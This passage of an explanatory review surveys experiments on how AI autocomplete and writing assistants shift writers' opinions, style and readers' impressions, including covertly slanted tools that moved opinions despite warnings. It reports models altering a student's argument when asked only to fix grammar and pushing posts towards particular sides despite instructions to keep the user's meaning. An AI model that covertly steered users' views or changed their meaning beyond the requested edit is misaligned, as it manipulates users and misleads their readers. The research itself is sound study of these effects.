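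In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some received suggestions about 24 words long from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group wrote without help. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics.

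On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure", people who had used the slanted autocomplete ended nearly half a point closer to its side than the control group, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That is nearly a quarter of the distance from "not sure" to "yes".

Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list. If the suggestions had worked only by giving people new arguments, the list should have worked about as well. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing. Autocomplete presented its arguments when people were looking for something to say, in words that fitted the sentence they had begun, whereas a reader can skim a list once and forget it.

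Roughly 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to ignore the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group from the start, but that difference probably made the measured shift smaller. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing were probably more sceptical of testing than average before they started.

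A writer can also reject a suggestion's words but keep its idea, for example by deleting a suggested sentence about cyberbullying and then writing their own on the same topic. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about how they had written with a slanted assistant, using replays of their sessions, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions. The topics in the suggestions strongly predicted the topics in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this link may run the other way, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. The interviewees felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

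Williams-Ceci's second experiment tracked how individuals' opinions changed. The team asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, then assigned each one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative or liberal, depending on the topic. On the death penalty, they leaned towards abolition. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view," and the tool suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

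The opinions of people who had AI suggestions again moved in the direction of the suggestions' slant, while the control group's opinions did not change. About three-quarters of the people who had suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

### Why the warnings may have failed

The team expected people to resist the slant if they knew about it. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

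The significance of this result depends on what the warning contained, and accounts of that differ. Dolan describes an explicit warning that the tool was biased, and Naaman's quoted remarks are consistent with that. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which is easier to disregard. Even with an explicit warning, writers still have the difficult task of working out what they would have thought without the slanted suggestion.

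Warnings have worked in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants classified images of tissue samples, first with AI recommendations and then without them. A message about the risk of AI errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. They could check each recommendation by seeing whether the sample had more dark or light cells, but someone writing an opinion essay has no comparable way to check a suggestion.

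*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, it persuaded them less if they perceived it as politically biased. People can see that a chatbot is arguing with them and can prepare a reply, but they may have less reason to argue with an autocomplete suggestion because it looks like a way to finish their own sentence. This could explain why a warning fails with autocomplete, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

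### Slants that many people would approve of

The same technique can serve purposes that many people support. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, asked 672 people to assess two equally qualified applicants, "Jennifer" and "John", for a job as a financial analyst. Participants read both résumés, then wrote about 150 words on each applicant from memory, with an autocomplete tool that used GPT-4o.

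For Jennifer, some participants received suggestions about competence, such as "confident in financial analysis", while others received suggestions about warmth, such as "social, friendly and approachable", or neutral ones, such as "organized and responsible". The suggestions for John were always neutral. If a participant started a critical sentence, the tool offered a criticism of the matching kind, such as "takes charge too much" for competence. The slant therefore affected which traits people mentioned, without pushing them to be more favourable overall.

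Participants had to display suggestions at least eight times but didn't have to use any. They accepted 73% of the suggestions for Jennifer, and accepted text made up 39% of the words in the evaluations of her. The competence suggestions added about three competence words per hundred compared with neutral suggestions.

The effects on decisions were smaller and less consistent. Each group had about 220 people:

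| Suggestions for Jennifer | Salary offered to Jennifer | Salary offered to John | Gap | Would hire Jennifer | People who would enjoy working with Jennifer more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 | 41.5% | 149 |
| Warmth | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 | 39.7% | 158 |
| Competence | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 | 44.6% | 126 |

The evidence does not establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the competence suggestions eliminated the salary gap. They tested the gap separately in each group and found it statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance) with neutral and warmth suggestions but not with competence suggestions. This can happen even if the size of the gap doesn't reliably differ between groups. The gap was also smaller with warmth suggestions than with neutral ones, which is hard to explain if stereotyped wording lowers women's pay.

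Hiring choices didn't differ reliably between groups. When participants chose who should lead a difficult project, 98 picked Jennifer after competence suggestions and 75 after warmth suggestions, but the competence group didn't differ reliably from the neutral group.

People who received competence suggestions rated Jennifer as less warm and friendly, and fewer expected to enjoy working with her. This effect was clearer, but the researchers had hoped to avoid it. Liu and colleagues think it may be a backlash against a woman who departs from expectations. Participants could also see their own evaluations while they rated the applicants' traits, so those ratings may partly reflect what they had just reread.

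Another experiment slanted suggestions towards politeness, and it did not change participants' opinions. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people for online chats about US gun laws and paired each with someone who disagreed. In some chats, one partner had a GPT-3 assistant. On every other turn, it held back the person's message and offered three rewordings. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their right to a different view, and one only made the message more polite. The writer could choose a rewording, edit it or send the original.

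Writers accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Their partners rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without the assistant did. The partners' willingness to respect opponents in general rose by about 2.5 points, and by about 6 points in chats long enough for four rounds of suggestions, which included only 44% of participants. The writers didn't report better conversations, but their willingness to respect their opponents rose similarly.

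Opinions on gun regulation shifted no more with the assistant than without it, and the topics of the messages stayed the same. Argyle and colleagues had designed the tool to avoid changing either, and they found the result reassuring. Two differences could explain why opinions did shift in the autocomplete experiments, though this experiment can't distinguish between them. Argyle's assistant favoured neither side of the gun debate, and writers had already composed a message before they saw an alternative, whereas autocomplete can supply an argument before the writer has thought of one.

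The assistant may still have changed what the partner believed about the writer. The partner saw only the final message, so when it included "I can see you care a lot about this issue", the partner couldn't tell whether the idea of saying so came from the writer or the software. The writer had approved the message, though, and may well have meant it.

### Pleasing the researchers, or finishing quickly

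Participants sometimes guess what an experiment is about and behave as they think the researchers want. Arnold and colleagues considered this the most serious threat to their result. They called the suggestions "shortcuts" to draw attention to speed, but at least one participant realized the researchers were interested in positive and negative wording.

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was for. Only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions, and most guessed it was about attitudes to social media or the use of writing assistants. The researchers also avoided placing the main opinion question straight after the writing task. These checks help address the concern that participants guessed the study's purpose and answered accordingly, although a person can go along with an assistant without being able to explain why.

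The warnings didn't change the size of the shift, which is some further evidence that a wish to please the researchers didn't cause it. People who learn that a tool is biased have a strong clue to the study's purpose, and many would probably assume that they were supposed to resist.

Paid participants also have a reason to hurry. Those in the social media experiment earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes on average, and accepting suggestions was an easy way to reach five sentences. The effect was larger among people who finished quickly. Jakesch and colleagues scored the posts from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good), and the average difference from the control group was 0.29. It was 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

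Convenience therefore explains part of the shift in writing, but a substantial effect remained among people who took their time. Participants chose their own pace, and the slower ones may have cared more about the topic, so this doesn't show that slowing down would protect a writer. Williams-Ceci's experiments provide stronger evidence that convenience isn't the whole explanation, because opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested words and so saved no typing.

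### What people believed beforehand

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistants seem to have shifted even these recollections, by 14% of the usual spread of answers.

That flaw doesn't undermine the main comparison, because people were randomly assigned to groups. It does affect any result that depends on whether a person originally agreed with the assistant, including the figures on who noticed the slant. The researchers may have counted people the assistant had won over as having agreed with it all along.

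Williams-Ceci's second experiment avoided the problem by collecting opinions weeks earlier, which gave people time to forget their exact answers. The control group showed that opinions weren't changing on their own.

### Replications and lasting effects

The two experiments by Williams-Ceci's team largely replicate the social media result, finding that participants' own opinions also shifted on other topics and with newer models. But the two teams share many members and used a similar method, so evidence from unconnected researchers would add more confidence than another experiment from the same group.

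Results on gender stereotypes are more mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a paper on student writing, cites two studies that seem to count against a strong effect. In the first, Baumler and Daumé (2026) found that people's stories stayed stereotyped even when a tool suggested words that went against the stereotypes. But the tool suggested only single words, which give a writer much less to adopt than a phrase or sentence. In the second, from 2023, students wrote peer reviews in German with AI help. The researchers found no gender bias in the students' writing, but they also found no significant bias in the suggestions, so the study doesn't show that writers can resist slanted ones.

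Less is known about how long the effects last. Williams-Ceci's team measured only short-term changes, so their results don't show whether opinions drifted back over the following weeks. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was "likely transient". They later told participants about the slant and gave them a link to a balanced overview of the debate.

Argyle and colleagues did contact their participants again, nearly three months after the chats, and found no evidence that the improvements in respect for opponents had lasted. They say this is typical after a single brief intervention. A change of opinion on a policy might be more or less lasting. Even if a writer's opinion soon changes back, a post they have published stays online, and a hiring decision may already have taken effect.

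### How strong the slant was

Most everyday writing tools have no hidden instruction to argue for one side. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what a tool with one could do. They had to repeat the instruction throughout the text to stop GPT-3 from following the writer's own view. An ordinary assistant would probably offer someone with a firm opinion more suggestions that agree with them. The size of these effects is therefore a better guide to what a company or government could achieve by slanting a tool than to what usually happens when people write an email.

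Jakesch and colleagues reply that their experiment may also understate the risk. Participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while people use real products repeatedly. Repeated use could strengthen the effect, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions, and a single session can't show which is more likely.

The method is also easy for anyone who operates a writing tool to copy. The researchers added two short instructions that users couldn't see, without retraining GPT-3 or writing any arguments themselves. A tool can also become slanted unintentionally. Arnold and colleagues trained a keyboard on a balanced set of reviews, and its suggestions still favoured praise.

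## Experiments with ordinary writing assistants

Other experiments compare what people write with and without a tool that nobody has deliberately slanted. Unlike the experiments with slanted autocomplete, these have mostly measured writing style and the opinions people express, and provide little evidence about the opinions they hold.

### Shorter captions

Arnold's restaurant experiment did not test writing without suggestions, but the same team did so in a later experiment on photo captions. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to write "specific and accurate" captions for 12 photographs each on a touchscreen. The keyboard always showed three likely next words for four of the photographs, showed them only when its confidence in them was fairly high for another four, and showed none for the rest.

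The researchers called a word predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions, so they could compare the wording.

| Suggestions | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredictable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Only when confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
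| Always | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 |

Captions written with suggestions contained about one fewer word that the keyboard had not predicted. Arnold and colleagues think some writers skipped words. For example, someone about to type "green" in "on a green tennis court" might see the keyboard suggest "tennis", tap it and leave out "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered at least one chance to skip a word this way. Writers may also have accepted a suggested word in place of a more precise one, such as "man" instead of "hitter". The team came up with these explanations after seeing the data and has not tested them separately.

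A missing colour rarely matters, although the task did ask for specific captions. Captions written with suggestions also contained far fewer typing errors, and participants found the work less tiring. But the keyboard was trained on a large collection of photo captions, so it was probably better at this task than an ordinary phone keyboard. Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards have effects this large.

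### Friendlier messages

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) tested part of the Google engineers' assumption that an unused smart reply does little harm. In the experiment, 219 pairs of people discussed a policy issue by text message, with each person randomly assigned to see Google's smart replies or not. Smart replies made up about 14% of the messages sent. People who could use them sent 10% more messages per minute, and their messages were slightly more positive. When the researchers excluded the smart replies from the analysis, the difference in tone was no longer statistically significant.

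In a second experiment, each of 291 pairs chatted with Google's suggested replies, suggestions that raters had judged positive, suggestions they had judged negative, or no suggestions. Conversations with the negative suggestions were more negative than those with Google's or the positive ones. Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having none, so the evidence that the commercial product cheers people up is weak. Once the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the remaining text hardly differed between the groups.

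Google's engineers seem to have been roughly right about unused suggestions, at least for the tone of a short chat. The slanted autocomplete, by contrast, shifted the opinions of people who accepted none of its words. One plausible reason is that the autocomplete offered whole arguments, while a smart reply contains little for a writer to borrow.

The suggestions people did accept affected the recipient. To isolate this effect, Hohenstein and colleagues used the random assignment of who could use smart replies. People felt closer to partners who used more smart replies and rated them as more cooperative. They also wrote back more positively, even in messages they typed themselves.

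But the more smart replies people thought their partner had used, the less cooperative they rated the partner. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). Suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or people may have suspected smart replies because the partner already seemed cold.

### Indian and American writers with the same suggestions

A suggestion that suits the average person in the training data may suit some groups better than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States who had spent their whole lives there, and randomly assigned some in each group an autocomplete tool that used GPT-4o. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four topics: a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival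 or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

The hidden instructions gave GPT-4o the topic and asked for suggestions of up to ten words, without mentioning a country. The researchers considered adding "Give American suggestions", but in a trial the model defaulted to Western suggestions with or without that line. It offered Indian suggestions after the writer typed something that pointed to India. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant wrote about the first public figure it suggested.

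Indian participants nevertheless relied on the tool more. Suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in their finished texts, compared with 42% for Americans. Both groups finished about a third faster than people without the tool.

To compare the essays, the researchers converted each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. They then scored the similarity of each pair of essays on the same topic, with 1 as the maximum. The average score for an Indian essay paired with an American one was 0.48 without the tool and 0.54 with it. Essays by people from the same country also became more alike.

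Because a similarity score can't show which group's writing changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. The tool moved Indian writers' essays closer to unassisted American essays (*d* = 0.22) than it moved American writers' essays to unassisted Indian ones (*d* = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the difference between them is even smaller. The statistical tests also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the results look more certain than they are.

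The researchers found similar evidence when they trained a simple program to tell from an essay's embedding whether the writer was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for unassisted essays and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with about 55% for guessing "Indian" every time. Emails about leave contain few references to food or festivals, so the tool seems to have changed style as well as subject matter. Better grammar probably wasn't the main cause, because errors counted by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the fall among Indian writers was not statistically significant.

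Examples from the essays show the kind of detail that was lost. One participant, writing without the tool, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. A participant who used the tool wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations", which would fit many festivals. An unassisted essay on biryani mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate their point, so the examples don't show how common such losses were.

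The tool may also have changed what people chose to write about. No Indian participant picked sushi as a favourite food without the tool, but sushi appeared in three essays written with it. Indian public figures featured in 13 of 24 essays written without the tool and 16 of 36 written with it. Agarwal and colleagues correctly say that these numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

*Homogenization*, a fall in the variety of style or content across writers, isn't limited to writers from different countries. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, summarizes two earlier experiments. Padmakumar and He found that people wrote less diverse argumentative essays, compared with one another, when they used a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made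 them more alike. Each writer can therefore have a good reason to use the tool even if readers end up with less variety.

### How AI help changes a reader's impression of the writer

Embeddings can detect that a text has changed, but it takes human readers to judge whether it gives a different impression of its author. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected such impressions on a large scale in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 adults in the UK to each respond to three political statements from a pool of 100, such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens."

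For each statement, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then generated another paragraph. The model received either the rating, the bullet points or the finished paragraph, chosen at random. These were leading models when the experiment began in June 2025, but newer ones have since replaced them.

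The researchers told writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed it in only 23% of cases, and most of the changes were minor. The researchers then asked which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone. Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience can't easily explain this, because they had already written their own paragraph. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

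A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs on 29 questions about the text and its writer. The researchers didn't mention AI to them. The main comparison excluded cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, since those AI versions would probably never have reached a reader. Including those cases didn't change the overall result.

AI help made writers seem more extreme in their political opinions by an average of 4.5 points and more confident by 7.8, on scales from 0 to 100. It also made them seem friendlier, much more optimistic and less angry. Readers were more likely to think the writer was well educated, had a high income and was a native English speaker. The odds of a higher rating for education were 5.3 times as high with AI.

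Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves, and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate. If the AI had only helped people say what they meant, the impressions should have become more accurate.

The size of the change depended on what the model received. Averaged over the 20 questions with 0–100 scales, ratings moved by 10.5 points when the model received only the agreement rating and 10.2 points when it received bullet points. When it received the whole paragraph, they moved by 6.0 points if the instruction was to "improve" it and 4.8 if it was to "rewrite" it. Drafting text for writers therefore changed how they came across about twice as much as editing their paragraphs did.

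The choice of model mattered much less. The average change was between 8.6 and 8.8 points for all three models, and no two produced significant changes in opposite directions.

AI help also made writers seem more alike. It raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually hesitant, but by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed very confident. Some of this gap could be due to chance, because a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers would look hesitant and leave more room for improvement. But that doesn't explain why perceived confidence also varied less across all the AI-assisted paragraphs, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points instead of 24.1.

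### Which changes writers would accept

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers whether they were "okay with" AI making various changes to how they came across. The writers answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

| Change in the reader's impression | Average change with AI | Writers' average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Text seems more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
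| Text seems clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Text seems more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Writer seems more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers welcomed most of the largest changes. They generally disliked the idea of AI altering how readers perceived their politics, emotions or background. AI altered those perceptions too, though often by less.

Writers therefore approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, although most said they didn't want that. This is likely partly because the change is hard to see. The 4.5-point shift is an average over thousands of paragraphs, while each writer saw only three AI versions of their own views, all clearer and better informed than the originals. A lack of general awareness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since people who were warned in a follow-up experiment didn't edit more.

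The participants also had little at stake. Someone writing to an employer or publishing under their own name might check the text more carefully, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether readers trust and believe the text more

In June 2026, the same team ran two more experiments to test whether these impressions affect what readers do. They used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main experiment, each pairing a writer's own paragraph with the AI version based on that writer's bullet points. The AI had changed readers' impressions a lot in half of the pairs and very little in the other half.

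In the first experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. In each round they read a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of it to give to the author. The researchers told them that the author would get three times the gift and could choose how much to send back. A reader who trusts the author should therefore give more. (In reality, the researchers fixed the returns in advance.)

In the second, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a political statement before and after reading a paragraph about it. The researchers measured, on a 100-point scale, how far each reader moved towards the paragraph's position.

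| Pairs of paragraphs | Extra money given to AI-assisted authors | Extra persuasion by AI-assisted text |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.56p | 1.41 points |
| AI changed impressions little | 0.58p | No reliable difference |
| AI changed impressions a lot | 2.49p | 2.87 points |

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the gains in trust and persuasion come specifically from AI that distorts how the writer appears. Their results fit that explanation, but readers may simply have trusted and believed the AI versions because they were better written, whether or not they also seemed more extreme. In the main experiment, the changes were larger when the writer's own paragraph was weaker, so the pairs with large changes probably contain more poor human paragraphs, which are easy to improve on. The researchers also selected the pairs by the average change across all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness.

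Readers in these experiments had no reason to suspect AI, and learning that a writer used it can reverse the benefit. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), people often thought less of an author after learning that AI had contributed. Some doubted the author's expertise, and one said that a well-written text seemed to lack a soul, although AI had supplied only 20% of it. Hohenstein's participants also judged partners harshly when they suspected them of using smart replies. The extra trust probably depends on readers assuming that the writer wrote the text without AI.

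### More neutral essays among heavy users

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the finding that AI makes writers seem more extreme. The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with a chat assistant, GPT-4o mini, which participants could use however they liked.

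Some participants barely used the assistant, so the researchers divided the 55 according to the participants' own reports and chat records. They counted 28 as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their essay with the assistant, and the other 27 as heavy users. Twelve people refused to let it write any of their essay.

GPT-4o then labelled each essay as arguing for the idea that money leads to happiness, arguing against it or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the people writing alone had stayed neutral, for example, about 51% of heavy users would have.

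Heavy users' essays contained about half as many pronouns and cited statistics and expert opinion more often. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone, and they didn't find the work noticeably easier. Light users' answers and essays were similar to those of people who wrote without the assistant.

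The comparison is weak because participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, but those who had it chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a program write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. The questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits but not about money, so it can't show whether heavy users started out more neutral. Comparing all 55 people who had the assistant with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure leaves out the light users.

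Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions, which may be true, but the comparison can't establish it. The loss of voice is easier to attribute to the assistant, because the assistant had written most of the text that heavy users were judging.

### More extreme or more neutral?

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

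| | Röttger and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A paragraph on a political statement | An essay on money and happiness |
| What the model received | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph | Whatever the participant typed |
| Compared with | The same writer's own paragraph | Essays by other people, who wrote alone |
| Measure | How extreme the writer seemed to readers | A label from GPT-4o: for, against or neutral |
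| Models | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |

The most important difference is probably the input. Röttger's models always had some indication of the writer's position and had to express it. They exaggerated most when they worked from bullet points. A list of reasons shows which side a writer is on but often not how firmly they hold that view, so the model may have added the firmness itself.

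Abdulhai's participants could ask for help without stating a position. One typed "How does money lead to happiness?", which assumes that it does. The assistant still began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted" and ended by listing its limits. The participant used the answer only as a source of arguments and wrote an essay that took a side, but someone who copied the answer would have submitted a fairly neutral text.

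Tests of models writing without a human co-writer give this explanation some support. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and by models on the same public debates. Where a debate had two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. Fully neutral or noncommittal essays were uncommon in both groups, at 7.2% for people and 9.4% for models. Models left to choose a position seem to argue less forcefully than people but still usually pick a side, so this tendency alone would not produce a large rise in neutral essays.

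The same assistant could therefore make a writer's opinion sound stronger or leave it out. If the parent on the school forum asked it to improve their cautious post, it might make their support for AI sound firmer. If they asked only for a post about AI in schools, it might list advantages and disadvantages without including their view.

The topics may also have contributed. A political statement prompts people to agree or disagree, while "it depends" is a familiar answer when people are asked whether money brings happiness.

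The measures also differ. Röttger's readers tended to rate the same writers as extreme, confident and clear, with a correlation of 0.60 between seeming extreme and seeming confident. Some of the increase in extremity may therefore come from clearer statements of the same position. GPT-4o's three labels would not show this change, because mild and fierce arguments in favour get the same label. An assistant could make more essays neutral and still make the rest more forceful.

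The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because Röttger's three models produced very similar results. But it can't be ruled out, since GPT-4o mini is smaller than those three and neither team tested the other's models.

The heavy users may also have been more neutral from the start, in which case there is little to explain. An experiment could settle much of this by having people record their opinion first, then randomly assigning them to give the assistant either their position or only the question. Both groups would write on the same topics, and the same readers would judge every text.

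## Tests of how models edit human text

Researchers can also test AI editing without involving the writer. They take texts that people wrote without AI, ask a language model to edit them, and compare the edits with the originals. They can have several models edit the same text, or have one model edit it under several instructions, which helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the instructions.

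The drawback of these tests is that they measure only the changes a tool offers, with no writer to reject any. Real writers would refuse some, though perhaps not many, since the writers in Röttger's experiment left most of the AI paragraphs unchanged.

### Eighty-six essays on self-driving cars

In their experiment on money and happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues could not know what the heavy users of AI would have written without it. They avoided that problem in a second test by using 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft, so the collection includes the changes that the students chose to make themselves.

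The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku. They used five kinds of instruction:

| Name of the condition | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar length |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
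| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas |

The name "minimal" is misleading because an instruction to rewrite an essay invites much more than a minimal edit. The results for this condition therefore don't show that models ignore requests to limit their changes.

To compare the versions, the researchers converted each essay into an embedding and plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into an area with no human essays.

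In general revisions, the models cut the number of pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased the number of adjectives by 57% to 90%, while students typically changed the count for each part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used more emotional words, both positive and negative. One student had joked that self-driving cars sounded like something from *Back to the Future*, and Gemini's expanded version replaced the reference to the film with "futuristic fiction".

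### When the request is only about grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models changed the meaning of essays even when the instruction mentioned only grammar. In their clearest example, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and the conclusion to say that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

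That edit made changes that no grammatical error in the original required. It removed "perhaps", turned a doubt about self-driving cars into a matter of timing, and reversed the student's reason. The sentence no longer makes sense, because drawbacks that don't outweigh the benefits are hardly an argument for waiting.

The researchers call such changes frequent but give no count, and one feature of the test probably made them more common. In the main runs, the models received the expert's comments along with an instruction to correct only the grammar. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they gave the models reasons to change more than the grammar.

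The researchers also ran the test without the comments, and the essays shifted much less. Measured with one embedding, grammar edits by Gemini shifted the essays by 0.012 without comments and 0.033 with them, while those by GPT-5 mini shifted them by 0.013 and 0.042. The comments therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the shift. The size of the shift also depended on the instruction. Measured with another embedding, GPT-5 mini without comments shifted the essays by 0.051 when correcting grammar and 0.240 when rewriting at a similar length.

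Asking a model only to fix the grammar therefore seems much safer than the main result suggests. But a student who also pastes in a teacher's comments, which is natural, may get a different essay back.

The full essays in the paper's appendix show mixed results. One student wrote that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5 mini's grammar edit softened this to "likely", limited it to "the near term", and added a recommendation to continue careful testing. The grammar edit of another essay kept the student's conclusion that they would not buy a self-driving car.

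In the second case, the student's own revision changed the argument more than the model did. The first draft weighed both sides and ended with a personal preference. The revision argued that society should not adopt the cars widely and added two new reasons, job losses and inattentive passengers. Students may change their own arguments, and an editing tool should not do it for them, but the comparison with human revisions still doesn't measure models against people who kept their meaning the same.

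This student kept most of the original sentences and added new ones, while the models reworded nearly everything. If human revisions moved less on the map because they kept more of the original wording, then distance on the map partly measures how much a reviser rephrased.

### Nine models and thirteen topics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) directly measured which side a text takes, which an essay's position on the map can't show. They tested nine models on 13 contested topics. The models came from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and anyone can download eight of them.

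The models had to turn single-sentence arguments from the internet into social media posts and improve posts from Twitter, now X. A LinkedIn button offered the second kind of edit for more than two years before the company withdrew it. The hidden instructions were to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The visible request was to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging, and each model produced five versions for every request.

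To score the opinion in a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), the researchers started with posts or arguments that people had already labelled by side. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the texts in favour and did the same for the texts against. They then measured how similar a new text was to each average, and converted the two similarities into a score:

score = e^(*f*/*T*) / (e^(*f*/*T*) + e^(*a*/*T*))

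Here *f* is the similarity to the average text in favour, *a* is the similarity to the average text against, and *T* is a constant that controls how sharply the score changes with the difference between *f* and *a*. A text equally similar to both averages scores 0.5. The researchers repeated this with five embedding models and combined the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The combined classifier correctly classified about 87% of the human-written Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments.

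The *directional bias* of an edit is the new score minus the old one. If edits only added noise, increases and decreases would roughly cancel out across many posts, but they mostly didn't. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tended to push posts towards gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. A few combinations of model and topic showed no reliable bias.

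Some of these directions look left-wing, but politics doesn't fully explain them. Gemma 3 12B, which the researchers examined most closely, pushed posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Models may simply make posts more positive, especially when asked to make them more engaging. Making a hostile post about a politician more positive usually makes it friendlier to that politician.

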